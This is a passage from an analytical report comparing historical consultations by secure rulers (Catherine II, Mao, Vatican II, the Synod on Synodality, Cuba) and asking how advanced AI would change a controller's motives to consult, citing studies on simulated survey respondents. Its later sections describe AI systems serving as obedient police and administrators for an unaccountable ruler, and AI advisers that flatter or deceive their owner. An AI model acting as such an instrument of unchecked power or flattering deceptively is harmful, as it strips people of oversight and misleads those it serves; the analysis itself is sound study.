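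Catherine suspended the full assembly in December 1768, when war broke out with the Ottoman Empire, and never recalled it. The Presidential Library's *Catherine the Great's “Instructions” to the Legislative Commission issued* calls the war a pretext. Smaller committees continued working until 1771, and their drafts were useful for some of her later laws, but she never produced a complete legal code. Presnyakov concludes that her later legislation deepened and extended serfdom.

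Catherine did get both of the usual benefits of consultation. She said the commission had given her information about the whole empire, and the Instruction made her famous among European philosophers. Zaretsky notes that she also told the deputies to offer her the title "Great", which she then declined.

It is harder to say whether they changed her mind. Catherine retreated from a reform she had considered, which is some evidence that she took the opposition seriously, but she seems to have yielded more to the nobles' power than to their arguments. Twenty years later she still complained that "I risk having stones hurled at me" whenever she called serfs people like any others. She guessed that fewer than twenty people had thought humanely about the subject when the assembly met. An assembly of serf-owners and would-be serf-owners was unlikely to correct its members' mistaken view of serfs,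 however freely they talked. A more secure empress could have overruled them, or given the serfs deputies of their own.

### Mao invites criticism

Mao Zedong was much more secure. By 1956 his party had won a civil war and faced no organised opposition, and his authority within the party had been unchallenged since 1945, according to *The 1957-1958 Anti-Rightist Campaign in China* (Vidal, 2016). Events abroad still gave him reasons to worry. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956, and Hungarians rose against their Communist government that October.

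Mao called for more open discussion under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom, let a hundred schools of thought contend", and in the spring of 1957 the party asked people outside it to criticise its officials. He thought this would improve the party's conduct and its relations with educated people. China had several million intellectuals and former capitalists who had served the old society, and Mao (1957) wrote in an article for party cadres that "we need them to work for us". Vidal says intellectuals hesitated for a long time and spoke up only when the authorities insisted.

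Some then questioned the party's right to rule. The editor Chu Anping complained of a "Party Empire". Posters at Beijing University called for the party to hand power to transitional governments, and a few attacked Mao himself, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Silence That Preceded China's Great Leap into Famine*.

Mao's article of 15 May shows him turning against the critics. He still called most of the criticism valid and wrote that the party must accept it, even when it came from "Rightists". But he told cadres to let the Rightists "run amuck for a time", since they would discredit themselves. He wrote that anyone who no longer accepted socialism and the party's leadership had no place in the People's Republic. In June the party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign.

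The party officially labelled 552,877 people as Rightists. That count leaves out relatives and people who received other labels, and Vidal puts the lowest generally accepted estimate of all victims at about a million. Some lost their jobs or part of their wages, and others went to prison or labour camps. After 1978 the party "corrected" nearly all the official cases, without compensation, but it refused to clear Chu Anping, who had died in 1966. In 1981 it still described the campaign as correct and necessary, apart from some excesses.

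Historians disagree about whether Mao had planned this from the start, though he encouraged the idea himself. In an editorial of 1 July, *Wen Hui Pao's Bourgeois Orientation Should Be Criticized*, he wrote that party newspapers had deliberately left hostile views unanswered between 8 May and 7 June, so that "poisonous weeds" would grow and the people would uproot them. He argued that this was an overt scheme, not the covert one some called it, because the party had warned its enemies in advance.

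Vidal reports most foreign researchers and many Chinese ones reject this account. They think Mao decided on repression around 15 May and then pretended to have planned it, to hide how badly he had misjudged the public mood. Other historians take positions in between. Alain Roux thinks Mao already knew who his opponents were and wanted to force party officials to attack them. Jean-Luc Domenach thinks the campaign was a trap that would also help Mao impose his own views as politics hardened.

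The claim that Mao had given fair warning is especially doubtful. His main speech on the subject, given in February 1957, appeared in print only on 19 June, heavily edited, after the crackdown had begun. Jenne points out in *People ask for criticism, but they only want praise* that the published version counted ideas as correct only if they strengthened socialism and party control, a condition absent from the original speech. Anyone who read it in June would have thought the critics had known the limits in February. Western scholars had no access to the unedited text until 1985, according to the notes to a Swedish translation, *Om rätta sättet att behandla motsättningar inom folket*.

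The majority view is more plausible but hardly more reassuring. If Mao's invitation was sincere, people who were right to think so still ended up in labour camps, because he changed his mind when they disputed the one thing he would not give up, and nothing prevented him from doing so.

Mao's security did not protect his critics either. In the 1 July editorial he argued that the state was "very secure", that it could afford to leave most Rightists unpunished, and that a great nation lost little by keeping a few of them around. One might hope for this reasoning from a ruler with nothing to fear, but the punishments went far beyond what he described. He may not have believed that the state was secure, or he may have found the criticism intolerable even though it could not hurt him.

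Mao also lost a source of information. The party began the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Officials reported imaginary harvests, and people who might have contradicted them had just seen critics punished.

### The Second Vatican Council

A pope is as secure in office as almost any ruler. The cardinals elect him for life, and church law gives nobody the power to judge or remove him. In 1870 the First Vatican Council declared that a pope could not err when he solemnly defined a doctrine, and many Catholics assumed that popes would no longer need councils.

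John XXIII called another council in 1959, three months after his election. No rebellion forced him to, and much of the Curia, the church's central administration in Rome, was unenthusiastic. He spoke of *aggiornamento*, or bringing the church up to date, and of unity with other Christians. He asked the world's bishops what the council should discuss, and about 2,000 replied. Commissions dominated by the Curia then wrote some seventy draft documents, most of which restated existing teaching.

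The bishops could easily have approved these drafts. On the first working day, in October 1962, officials expected them to elect new commissions made up largely of the people who had written the drafts. Two cardinals asked for a delay so that the bishops could get to know one another and propose their own candidates, and the bishops applauded. That November, 1,368 bishops voted to stop discussing the draft on the sources of revelation and 822 voted to continue, which left the majority about a hundred votes short of the two-thirds it needed. John XXIII withdrew the draft anyway and gave it to a new commission that included its critics.

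The bishops' discussion of religious liberty was a debate about ends. Nineteenth-century popes had condemned the idea that everyone should be free to practise any religion. The Church usually taught that a Catholic state should favour Catholicism and could restrict public worship by other faiths, although it could tolerate them to avoid a greater evil. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, who ran the Vatican's doctrinal office, defended this position. He argued that error could not have rights and that the state, like individuals, had duties to God.

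His opponents argued that rights belong to people, including people who are mistaken, and that forced faith is not faith. The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray had developed a version of this argument in the 1950s, until his superiors told him to stop writing about it. The council's organisers left him out of the first session. He attended as an expert from 1963 and became one of the main drafters of the new text.

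Bishops also had practical reasons to support religious freedom. Those from Communist countries wanted to demand freedom for their own churches, which was awkward while the church denied it to Protestants in Spain. American bishops were tired of hearing that Catholics would abolish religious freedom if they ever became a majority. The opponents' best argument was that earlier popes had taught the opposite, so a change would suggest that the church could be wrong.

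John XXIII died in 1963, and his successor, Paul VI, continued the council. In November 1964 its leaders postponed a vote on a draft declaration on religious liberty at the request of the draft's opponents. Hundreds of bishops petitioned the pope to overturn the postponement. He refused, but promised that the subject would come first at the next session. In December 1965 the bishops approved the declaration, *Dignitatis Humanae*, by 2,308 votes to 70. It says that everyone has a right to immunity from coercion in religious matters, and that traditional teaching on people's duty towards the true religion remains intact. Franco's government, which had restricted Protestant worship for decades, passed a law on religious freedom in 1967.

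Participating bishops could disagree fairly safely. During one debate Ottaviani spoke well past his time limit, and the presiding cardinal switched off his microphone to applause. Theologians had less protection, as Murray's experience shows.

The council clearly changed what the church officially pursued, but whether it changed a pope's mind is less certain. John XXIII had already affirmed a right to worship according to conscience in a letter of April 1963, and Paul VI wanted a declaration on religious liberty. The Curia's conservatives, who lost the argument, were the popes' subordinates.

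### The birth control commission

Paul VI kept two subjects away from the bishops, who might have disagreed with him. One was the rule that priests in the Latin church must not marry. The other was contraception, which Pius XI had condemned in 1930. When several cardinals raised contraception at the council in 1964, Leo Suenens of Belgium begged the church to avoid another Galileo affair. The pope told the council to leave contraception to a special commission.

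John XXIII had created this commission in 1963 with six members. Paul VI enlarged it to about seventy, including doctors, economists and a few married couples. Patrick and Patricia Crowley, who led an American organisation for Catholic families, brought letters from couples about relying on the rhythm method, the only kind of family planning the church allowed apart from abstinence. Some members who supported the ban when they joined later changed their minds.

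By 1966 the theologians on the commission favoured change by 15 votes to 4. The pope then had a group of cardinals and bishops vote on whether contraception was always wrong. Nine said no, three said yes, and three abstained. One of the minority's arguments concerned the church's authority rather than contraception itself. They reasoned that if the ban was mistaken, the church had wrongly told millions of people that they were committing grave sins, while the Anglicans, who had accepted contraception in some cases in 1930, had been right. People would then have little reason to trust the church on other moral questions.

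Paul VI considered the matter for two more years and kept the ban. In *Humanae Vitae* (1968), he wrote that he could not treat the commission's conclusions as final because its members had not fully agreed and some of their reasoning departed from the church's constant teaching.

The commission deliberated better than the council in some ways. It was small, its members listened to evidence from people the ruling would affect, and many of them came to reject the view their ruler had inherited. Paul VI may have been undecided, so the commission's advice could have changed his decision. But he was free to reject it, and he did. Newspapers had published the commission's reports in 1967, so Catholics knew that most of his advisers disagreed with him. Many Catholics ignored the ban and stayed in the church.

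### The Synod on Synodality

Paul VI founded the Synod of Bishops in 1965 as a permanent body to advise the pope. In October 2021, Pope Francis used it to open a much broader consultation on "synodality," which roughly means that the whole church listens and discerns together. Francis wanted a church less dominated by priests and bishops, at a time when sexual abuse scandals had badly damaged trust in the clergy.

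The synod began with meetings in parishes, and 112 of the 114 national and regional bishops' conferences sent summaries to Rome. Participation was often low. The American bishops estimated that 700,000 people had taken part, or about 1% of the country's Catholics. Many summaries included requests for a larger role for women and a warmer welcome for gay people. Francis also let lay people, including more than fifty women, vote at the synod's assemblies in Rome for the first time.

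Between the assemblies of October 2023 and October 2024, Francis gave ten subjects to study groups. A group under the Vatican's doctrinal office studied which ministries women could hold, and another studied how the church should approach controversial moral questions. This was defensible, because a month-long assembly of more than 350 people is poorly suited to detailed theology, but it removed the most divisive subjects from the only body in which ordinary Catholics had votes. In 2024, while the group on women's ministries was still at work, Francis told an American television interviewer that he would not ordain women as deacons, the lowest rank of ordained clergy.

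In October 2023 the assembly could not agree even on using the term "LGBTQ+" in its report. Two months later Pope Francis let priests give informal blessings to same-sex couples. One of the largest changes of the period was therefore the pope's decision, and many African bishops refused to apply it.

The final document, of October 2024, dealt mostly with how the church should make decisions. It called for stronger local councils and more accountability for bishops. Every paragraph won the necessary two-thirds majority, but the one that left the question of women deacons open received 97 votes against, more than any other. Popes usually write their own text after a synod. Francis instead adopted the document unchanged, but only after he had moved the hardest questions elsewhere.

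Francis died in April 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, kept a plan for local churches to put the document into practice and for an assembly in Rome to review their progress in October 2028. He gave the study groups more time and added two new ones, on the liturgy and on the powers of bishops' conferences. In a September 2025 interview, he said he had no intention at present of changing the teaching on women deacons. In December 2025 the Vatican published the findings of a separate commission, which opposed ordaining women as deacons but did not make a definitive judgment.

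Unlike Catherine's commission, the synod has survived a change of ruler. So far it has changed who takes part in discussions far more than it has changed doctrine. Its supporters would reply that this was the aim, and that a church with better habits of discussion may settle the other questions later. This resembles the hope that a short period of reflection will lead to a longer one, and testing it will take decades.

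### Cuba's Family Code

The Communist Party of Cuba has allowed no legal opposition since the 1960s, and the constitution declares socialism irrevocable. In 2018 the government invited comments on a draft of the current constitution. The article that drew the most comments defined marriage as a union of two people, which would have made same-sex marriage possible. Evangelical churches campaigned hard against it. The government removed the wording and promised a referendum on a new family code that would deal with marriage.

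From February to April 2022, officials held more than 79,000 neighbourhood meetings about the draft code. They counted about 6.5 million participants and more than 400,000 proposals, and reported that about 62% of the opinions were favourable. The drafters then changed nearly half the articles, though often only in wording, and kept the main reforms. The code legalised same-sex marriage, adoption by same-sex couples and unpaid surrogacy, and it replaced parents' "authority" over their children with "responsibility" for them.

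In September about 67% of voters said yes and 33% said no, with a turnout of around 74%. Three years earlier the official vote for the constitution had been about 87%. It was extraordinary for Cuba that a third of voters rejected a government proposal, and this suggests that the authorities had not simply invented the figure. Some people probably voted no to protest against shortages and power cuts, so the result is a poor measure of opinion on marriage.

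The contest was not fair. State media and President Miguel Díaz-Canel campaigned for a yes vote, and opponents had no comparable access to the public. The courts had recently imprisoned hundreds of people for joining the July 2021 protests. Many Cubans criticised same-sex marriage at neighbourhood meetings, but they could not safely criticise one-party rule. Some gay activists also objected that the government had put their rights to a vote but passed a harsher penal code the same year without one.

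Although it might have lost, the party held the vote because it had publicly promised one in 2019 and the code would probably have provoked more resistance without one. It also wanted to improve a reputation that still suffered from the labour camps to which it had sent gay men in the 1960s. The party cared about the result, but neither outcome would have put its own position at risk.

The best evidence of influence comes from 2018, when the government dropped one of its own proposals, at least for a time. As in Russia, the consulted public was more conservative than its rulers. The consultation delayed a right for Cuban couples by more than three years, until a later vote granted it.

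### Comparing the cases

The four conditions of genuineness clearly distinguish these cases. The birth control commission has its own row because its outcome differed so much from the council's.

| Consultation | Value questions on the agenda | Dissent safe | Result not fixed beforehand | Result can change the ruler's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's commission | Serfdom, by accident; never absolute rule | Mostly, for deputies; serfs had none | Yes, but no votes | She retreated, mainly under pressure |
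| Hundred Flowers | Yes, for a few weeks | No | Yes, on the majority view | No |
| Second Vatican Council | Yes, with two subjects reserved | Mostly, for bishops | Yes | Yes, where the pope agreed |
| Birth control commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but the pope refused |
| Synod on Synodality | Yes, until the study groups took the hardest | Mostly | Partly | Mainly on procedure |
| Cuba's Family Code | Yes, on the family; never on one-party rule | On the family, mostly | Partly | Yes, in 2018 |

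Only the Second Vatican Council comes close to meeting all four conditions. There, an unelected and practically irremovable ruler let other people rewrite the aims of his institution. It would be a stronger example if the popes had opposed religious liberty at first and lost the argument.

Except in the Hundred Flowers campaign, the rulers tried to keep certain subjects out of the debate, and usually succeeded. Catherine excluded her absolute power, Paul VI celibacy and contraception, and the Cuban party socialism. Mao announced his limits too late for anyone to follow them. The consultations went best when the ruler already leaned towards change or could accept either answer.

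The first and last cases also show that the ruler is not the only danger. Honest consultation would have preserved serfdom in 1767, and in 2018 it held back same-sex marriage. People who favour the long reflection expect views to improve when participants have time and good arguments. The Russian deputies had seventeen months, but most of those who would have gained from reform were not there to argue for it.

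### Is a pope a good model for a controller?

The most encouraging evidence comes from the church, but a controller of advanced AI would be in a different position in several respects.

A pope relies on voluntary cooperation. Catholics in most countries can stop attending, stop donating or join another church, and the Vatican has no army to make them stay. A bishop who finds a teaching indefensible may not enforce it, as happened with contraception and the blessings of 2023. John XXIII was secure in his office, but he could not have modernised the church by decree alone. He depended on other people's work and belief about as much as any ruler in history. A controller with AI administrators and police would not depend on people in this way.

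Popes also inherit a tradition that limits them. They see themselves as guardians of a revelation they did not write, and they have a centuries-old procedure for calling bishops together. When John XXIII wanted advice about the church's direction, he could call a council, which bishops already understood. But Paul VI, bound by the same tradition, rejected his own commission's advice because he thought he had no right to contradict his predecessors. A controller without such a tradition would find it easier to change his mind but would have less reason to consult anyone.

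The participants were also unusual. All the bishops at the council shared a creed, and popes had appointed nearly all of them. They argued about what their faith required, which is much easier than a discussion among people who disagree about whether God exists. Popes are also old. John XXIII was 76 when he was elected and died before the council's second session, so he was arranging a future he would not control. A younger ruler, or one who expected medicine to extend his life by centuries, would be risking his own future.

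John XXIII believed that there was a truth about how the church should live, and that the bishops, with the help of the Holy Spirit, might see parts of it that he did not. He does not seem to have called the council mainly to make Catholics obey him or to find out what his officials were doing. A similar belief could lead a secular ruler to consult the public. If he thinks that some values really are better than others, and that he may have them wrong, then other people's moral judgments are evidence about something he wants to know. This gives him a reason to ask about ends that does not depend on fear or on needing anyone's labour.

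It is unclear how many powerful people have this kind of humility. Paul VI had a good deal of it and agonised over contraception for years, but he finally trusted his predecessors over his advisers. Catherine thought she knew better than her deputies, and she was right about serfdom.

### The consultations that never happened

These five cases cannot show how often secure rulers open questions of value to debate. Historians study Catherine's commission because it met and left records. An emperor who briefly considered consulting his subjects about serfdom and decided against it left nothing to study, as did the far larger number who never considered it. More examples would not solve this problem. Chile's generals lost a plebiscite in 1988, and a king of Bhutan gave up power that his subjects had not asked him to surrender, but these are also rulers who did something remarkable.

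Popes are a partial exception, because there is a complete list of them. The Council of Trent closed in 1563. Of the next 37 popes, from Pius V to John XXIII, only two called a general council. The first of these councils, in 1870, is best known for declaring the pope infallible. So in four centuries only John XXIII called a council that greatly changed the church's aims in the direction of openness, although the church had an accepted procedure for consulting its bishops and believed that God guides them. Popes also consulted in smaller ways, so the count understates how often they took advice. But rulers without such a procedure have probably consulted less often.

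The surviving cases may also be unrepresentative because rulers are more likely to call a debate about values if they expect to like the outcome, as the Cuban government did, or if they already want change and need allies against their own officials, as John XXIII did. Rulers who are content with their values have less reason to call one, yet their mistakes are the ones a debate would most need to correct. Even if every recorded consultation had gone as well as the Second Vatican Council, we would learn little about what would happen if a contented ruler were persuaded to hold one.

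## What would advanced AI do to the motives for consulting?

Most of the rulers described so far consulted people because they needed to know what their subjects thought or what their officials were doing, or because they needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to go along with a decision. A controller could use advanced AI to learn what people think without asking them, and to do the work of the soldiers and clerks. He might then have only less practical reasons to consult, such as vanity, conscience or curiosity about what is right.

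### Finding out without asking

A ruler can already learn a lot about his subjects without speaking to them. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) notes that pollsters have spent more than a decade estimating public opinion from what people write online. Records of behaviour can be even more useful. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes a small language model trained on shoppers' clicks that predicted their next actions better than leading general-purpose models did.

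A state can also use its own records. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing and similar work, in countries from the United States to China. They found that pooling administrative data for law enforcement helped governments act in authoritarian ways, even in democracies. They also note that AI greatly reduces the labour needed for mass surveillance.

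These methods solve part of the dictator's dilemma. A frightened man can easily lie on a questionnaire, but he will find it harder to fake everything he buys, reads and says to his friends for ten years. He may still try once he knows he is being watched.

In the earlier example, a ruler gained 100 if he chose the right policy, and he gave policy A a 0.6 probability of being right. An honest consultation that was right 80% of the time raised his expected gain from 60 to 80. Suppose an AI system can now work out the right policy from people's behaviour 90% of the time. He can expect 90 without asking anyone. If he also consults the public, and the consultation's errors are independent of the AI's, he faces one of four situations.

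| AI's inference | Public's answer | Chance that A is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 98% | A |
| A | B | 77% | A |
| B | A | 40% | B |
| B | B | 4% | B |

He should follow the AI every time, so the consultation adds nothing. It could change his choice only if it were right more than about 86% of the time. Even a consultation that was right 90% of the time would add just 1.8 to his expected gain, compared with 30 before he had the AI.

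Rulers also consult the public to supervise their officials, as China's leaders do. If those officials were AI systems that followed the ruler's orders and reported truthfully, he would have much less use for complaints about them. People would still have local problems such as blocked drains, but sensors could report those.

### How well do language models predict survey answers?

The 90% in the example is an assumption. Researchers have tested a similar assumption with *silicon sampling*, in which a language model answers a survey as if it were a person of a given age, sex, income and so on. The models do well on some questions and badly on others.

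In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built 1,000 simulated Americans from census records and gave them political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 real interviews. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict how each would answer 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 percentage points but varied widely.

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
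| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The method worked on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer and pollsters have published thousands of results. It did much worse where people's preferences were unsettled. Adding simulated people barely helped, because the errors came from the model, not the sample size. Morris and his colleagues work with Verasight, a firm that surveys real people and so has an interest in this conclusion. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is a harder test because it compares the simulated polls with actual election results. In 14 races, they typically missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls.

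Imam, who wrote *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), has the opposite interest because he founded a company that sells simulations. He tested whether models could predict how the answers of groups such as young women differ from the national result. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the difference correctly about 80% of the time. However, the models were given the national result, which someone had already obtained by asking the public. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) also finds that simulations are most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey.

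Predicting individuals is harder. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent to imitate each one. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of his answers, his agent would get 68% right (0.85 × 80%). Agents that knew only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same measure, so the interviews added roughly 15 points. The polling company Gallup has since built agents from about 1,000 interviews of its own. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report promising results on subjects close to those covered in the interviews, but say that the agents will not replace real people in Gallup's published estimates.

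The results on values are poor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, immigration and what is morally justifiable. The models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at predicting individuals' answers than a simple table of the most common answer among people of the same country, age, sex and so on. They reproduced overall results reasonably well. The models also relied far too much on stereotypes. An American's politics explains only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but the models answered as if it explained up to 67%.

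Stereotyped simulations would mislead a ruler about who disagrees with him. Smith's Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), finds that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) examined each person's whole set of answers and found that all six models tested missed many of the combinations found among real people. A devout socialist who opposes immigration and wants to colonise Mars might have no counterpart in the simulation. Simulated people may also be too agreeable. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites research in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had declined to buy. A ruler who polled such a population would hear too little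 criticism, as he would from real people who fear him.

These failures may not last. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model specialised in predicting people. On 15 studies not used in its training, its error in matching the spread of human answers was roughly half that of leading general models. The stronger general models did worse than a weaker one, which suggests that current training makes them good at many tasks but not at imitating people. A controller could train a system to predict people using the private records of an entire population, which no academic has been able to do.

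### Opinions that nobody has formed yet

Better data would not help a ruler predict an opinion that does not exist. Recht (2026) argues in *Frontiers in Making up People* that a measurement must be tied to something that exists. A fisherman may have no view on whether humanity should create trillions of digital minds. He might form one after hearing arguments, asking questions and learning that his sister disagrees. Until then, a ruler who recorded every word he said could not learn his view, because he would not have one.

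People form opinions while being consulted, even on more familiar subjects. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. About 36% of the participants were undecided at the start, and only about 3% at the end. A survey before the event would have missed the opinions that about a third of the participants went on to form.

This could restore the value of consulting on unfamiliar questions. Suppose the AI in the example is right only 60% of the time when people have not yet formed a view, which is no better than the ruler's own first guess. An honest consultation that is right 80% of the time would then be worth 20 to him again. A long reflection would take up unfamiliar questions of this kind, such as those about digital minds and distant galaxies.

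But the ruler would have to care what people would think on reflection. A ruler who wants to give people a future they would endorse can use their considered opinions, while one who wants to cover the galaxy with monuments to himself doesn't need them.

He might also have AI simulate the argument. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes proposals for "proxy citizens", language models that would forecast people's votes on new proposals and fill empty places in deliberations. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tested this idea on the Shin-Kori poll. They built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six.

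The simulated citizens reached the opposite conclusion from the real ones. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57% to 59%. Jang and colleagues tried six models, and with each one most of the agents ended up opposing completion, with support ranging from 31% to 49%. Yet every model could give the real panel's recommendation when asked directly.

The agents' debates looked convincing because the agents gave reasons, replied to each other and often changed their minds. But agents that talked only to themselves reached much the same positions, so most of the change had little to do with hearing others. In another test, Jang and colleagues gave agents the same argument with different labels. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement, but far fewer did when it was labelled as another participant's.

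*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) found similar problems using data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 voters. The real participants' hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, while that of voters simulated by GPT-5.1 rose by 0.50. Three other models overstated the real decrease by a factor of five to seven, and a fifth model showed almost no change.

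Neither study proves that simulated deliberation cannot work. Wali and Tayyab used models that are now well behind the best, and their simulated voters mostly read briefing papers, whereas the real voters had met for structured discussion. Jang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the simulated debates were much shorter than the real three-day session.

A careful ruler would still need to check the simulation, and repeating it would not be enough. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from a research group's blog, summarises a study in which AI samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing human ones. The obvious check is to hold some real deliberations and compare the results. That might keep him consulting for a while, but he would have little reason to continue if the simulation matched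 the real results every time.

Even a perfect simulation would not change the public's views. If a model correctly predicted that people would accept digital minds as equals after a year of argument, a ruler who acted on the prediction would still be imposing a view they did not yet hold, because they would not have had the argument. He could do their learning for them, but not what Torges calls "becoming", the part of reflection that changes what people value.

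### Losing the audience

Legitimacy depends on people believing in a ruler's right to command, and AI could replace the people whose belief rulers have had most reason to worry about. Weber thought that every ruler needed his staff to hold this belief. A policeman without it might refuse to fire on a crowd, and Franco and Pinochet each seem to have held a plebiscite largely with a few senior officers in mind. A machine that follows its controller's instructions will fire however the public votes, so he would not need a plebiscite to secure its obedience.

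Ordinary subjects would matter less too. The Vietnamese government had few inspectors, so it benefited when consultation made firms more willing to admit safety auditors. A ruler with cameras and sensors in every factory would not need the owners' permission to inspect them, and might not need the owners at all if machines ran the factories. Przeworski found that private opposition in Poland made little difference as long as nobody could act on it, and AI could make people permanently unable to act.

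Foreign governments might remain an audience for public consultation for longer, since a country with its own advanced AI could still threaten a controller or refuse to trade with him. But that country would probably care more about his weapons than about whether he had asked his subjects what they valued. A ceremonial consultation would be enough for a government that only wanted an excuse to deal with him.

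These audiences would not all disappear at once. A ruler who still needed engineers to build chips but no longer needed farmers would have good reason to consult the engineers, and perhaps to offer them a real say, but less reason to consult the farmers. The order in which AI replaces people could therefore determine whose values a ruler asks about, and the people he still needs are likely to be a small and unusual group.

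AI would also make consultation much cheaper. A system that can talk to a billion people at once, in their own languages, could run a worldwide discussion for almost nothing, so even a ruler who only slightly wants approval might hold one. But the main obstacle to genuine consultation has always been that a ruler who promises to act on the result might hate it. Lower costs do not reduce that risk, so they would more likely lead to extra rituals than to genuine consultation. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces, and a ruler could afford any number of those.

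### Could AI flattery replace public approval?

A ruler who no longer needs anyone's obedience may still want to feel that he deserves his position. Barker's examples of self-legitimation include rulers who built palaces and columns that few of their subjects would see. AI could offer more responsive reassurance by writing the ruler's biography, praising his decisions every morning and showing him simulated crowds who adore him.

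This might satisfy a ruler who only wants to feel admired. Many rulers have enjoyed praise from courtiers who had little choice but to give it. But people generally value praise less when they know they arranged it, and a ruler who ordered his AI to admire him would know he had arranged its praise, unless he also had it deceive him.

A secure ruler might prefer an honest AI adviser, because its approval would mean more if it also criticised him when he deserved it. Such an adviser would be an improvement on courtiers, but it would give him another reason not to ask the public. If a well-informed and truthful adviser tells him that he governs well, a vote of frightened or poorly informed people adds little reassurance.

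Neither machine could satisfy a ruler who believes that only the consent of the people he rules can give him the right to rule them. He needs actual people to consent, and they must be free to refuse, since forced consent would not give him that right. This belief would give a secure ruler a selfish reason to make dissent safe and leave the result open. It is hard to guess how many rulers would hold it. Autocrats who claim to rule at the people's request now have audiences that expect them to say so, and some might drop the claim once those audiences no longer mattered.

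The desire for peers' respect could also survive as a motive for consulting. A controller may want the respect of colleagues, friends, children or counterparts abroad, and if they thought that a decent ruler consults the public, he might do it to keep their good opinion. European philosophers admired Catherine for her Instruction. Peers with their own AI systems would be harder to fool with a rigged consultation than the foreign admirers of the past. But they might just as easily respect something else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a possible future in which people compete to own the most impressive galaxy-sized works of art. A ruler whose friends competed in that way would not gain their respect by holding a convention on ethics.

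### Does secure power make people better or worse?

So far the ruler's character has stayed fixed. Writers on AI safety disagree about what complete security would do to it.

Optimists argue that advanced AI would improve most people. They think that most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have behaved badly mainly because they were afraid, misinformed or short of money. A king who lost his throne might be killed, so he had reason to strike first. His ministers lied to him about the harvest, and feeding his peasants better left less for his army. A controller with a loyal and truthful AI would have none of these problems. He could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and he would have centuries to outgrow his grudges.

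The optimists also expect him to hear criticism. Nobody could hurt him, so he could safely let people call him a tyrant and a fool. He would probably wonder whether they had a point and ask his AI, which would tell him the truth unless he had instructed it not to. On this view, people learn best when they feel safe and are told the truth.

Pessimists reply that people have usually suffered more when their rulers were less accountable to them. Their best example is Leopold II, who treated people very differently depending on how much power they had over him. As king of the Belgians, he had to work with a parliament and was a fairly ordinary constitutional monarch. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo, where he answered to nobody and his agents used forced labour and mutilation to collect rubber while millions of people died.

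The pessimists also doubt that a ruler would keep an adviser who contradicted him. Rulers tend to prefer people who agree with them, and an AI built to agree could lead its owner further and further from reality. Even a ruler with no cruel wishes might never get round to examining his values. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and AI could keep him entertained and free of trouble for as long as he liked.

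Leopold's rule of the Congo is consistent with both views. No one there could restrain him, but he also wanted money from it, and the optimists expect such greed to fade when machines can produce everything. Separating the two explanations would require a ruler who was completely secure, extremely rich and well informed, and there has never been one. Mao comes closest on security, at least inside China, and he punished the critics he had invited, which is some evidence against the idea that a secure ruler will tolerate criticism. The optimists could answer that Mao was still worried about events in Hungary and the Soviet Union.

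Even if the optimists are right, they are mostly describing private thought. The ruler improves by talking to his AI, and other people's criticisms are material for those conversations. Free speech alone could supply those criticisms, so he would not have to ask anyone anything. He would decide which criticisms were good, and the critics could not make him answer. The outcome might be excellent, but it would be one man's reflection, which this report classifies as "no consultation".

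Greater kindness might even make a ruler less likely to consult. If he knows he means well, and his AI confirms it, he may see no need to ask people who know less than he does. Catherine thought more humanely about serfs than her deputies did, and an enlightened controller might conclude from her experience that assemblies slow down reform. But kindness could also make him want to share power, or respect people's wish to decide for themselves. We can't tell from the optimists' case for improvement which of these would happen.

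If the pessimists are right, both kinds of reflection are unlikely, because a ruler who cannot tolerate disagreement from his own adviser will not invite it from the public.

### Reflection that leaves the conclusion alone

Power might also leave a ruler's opinions unchanged, neither improving nor corrupting him. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to do whatever is best and would change course if she learned she was wrong about what that was, so she has a reason to question her aims. Another wants particular things, such as protecting nature or spreading his faith. He believes they are best but would not give them up if he turned out to be mistaken, so he lacks that reason.

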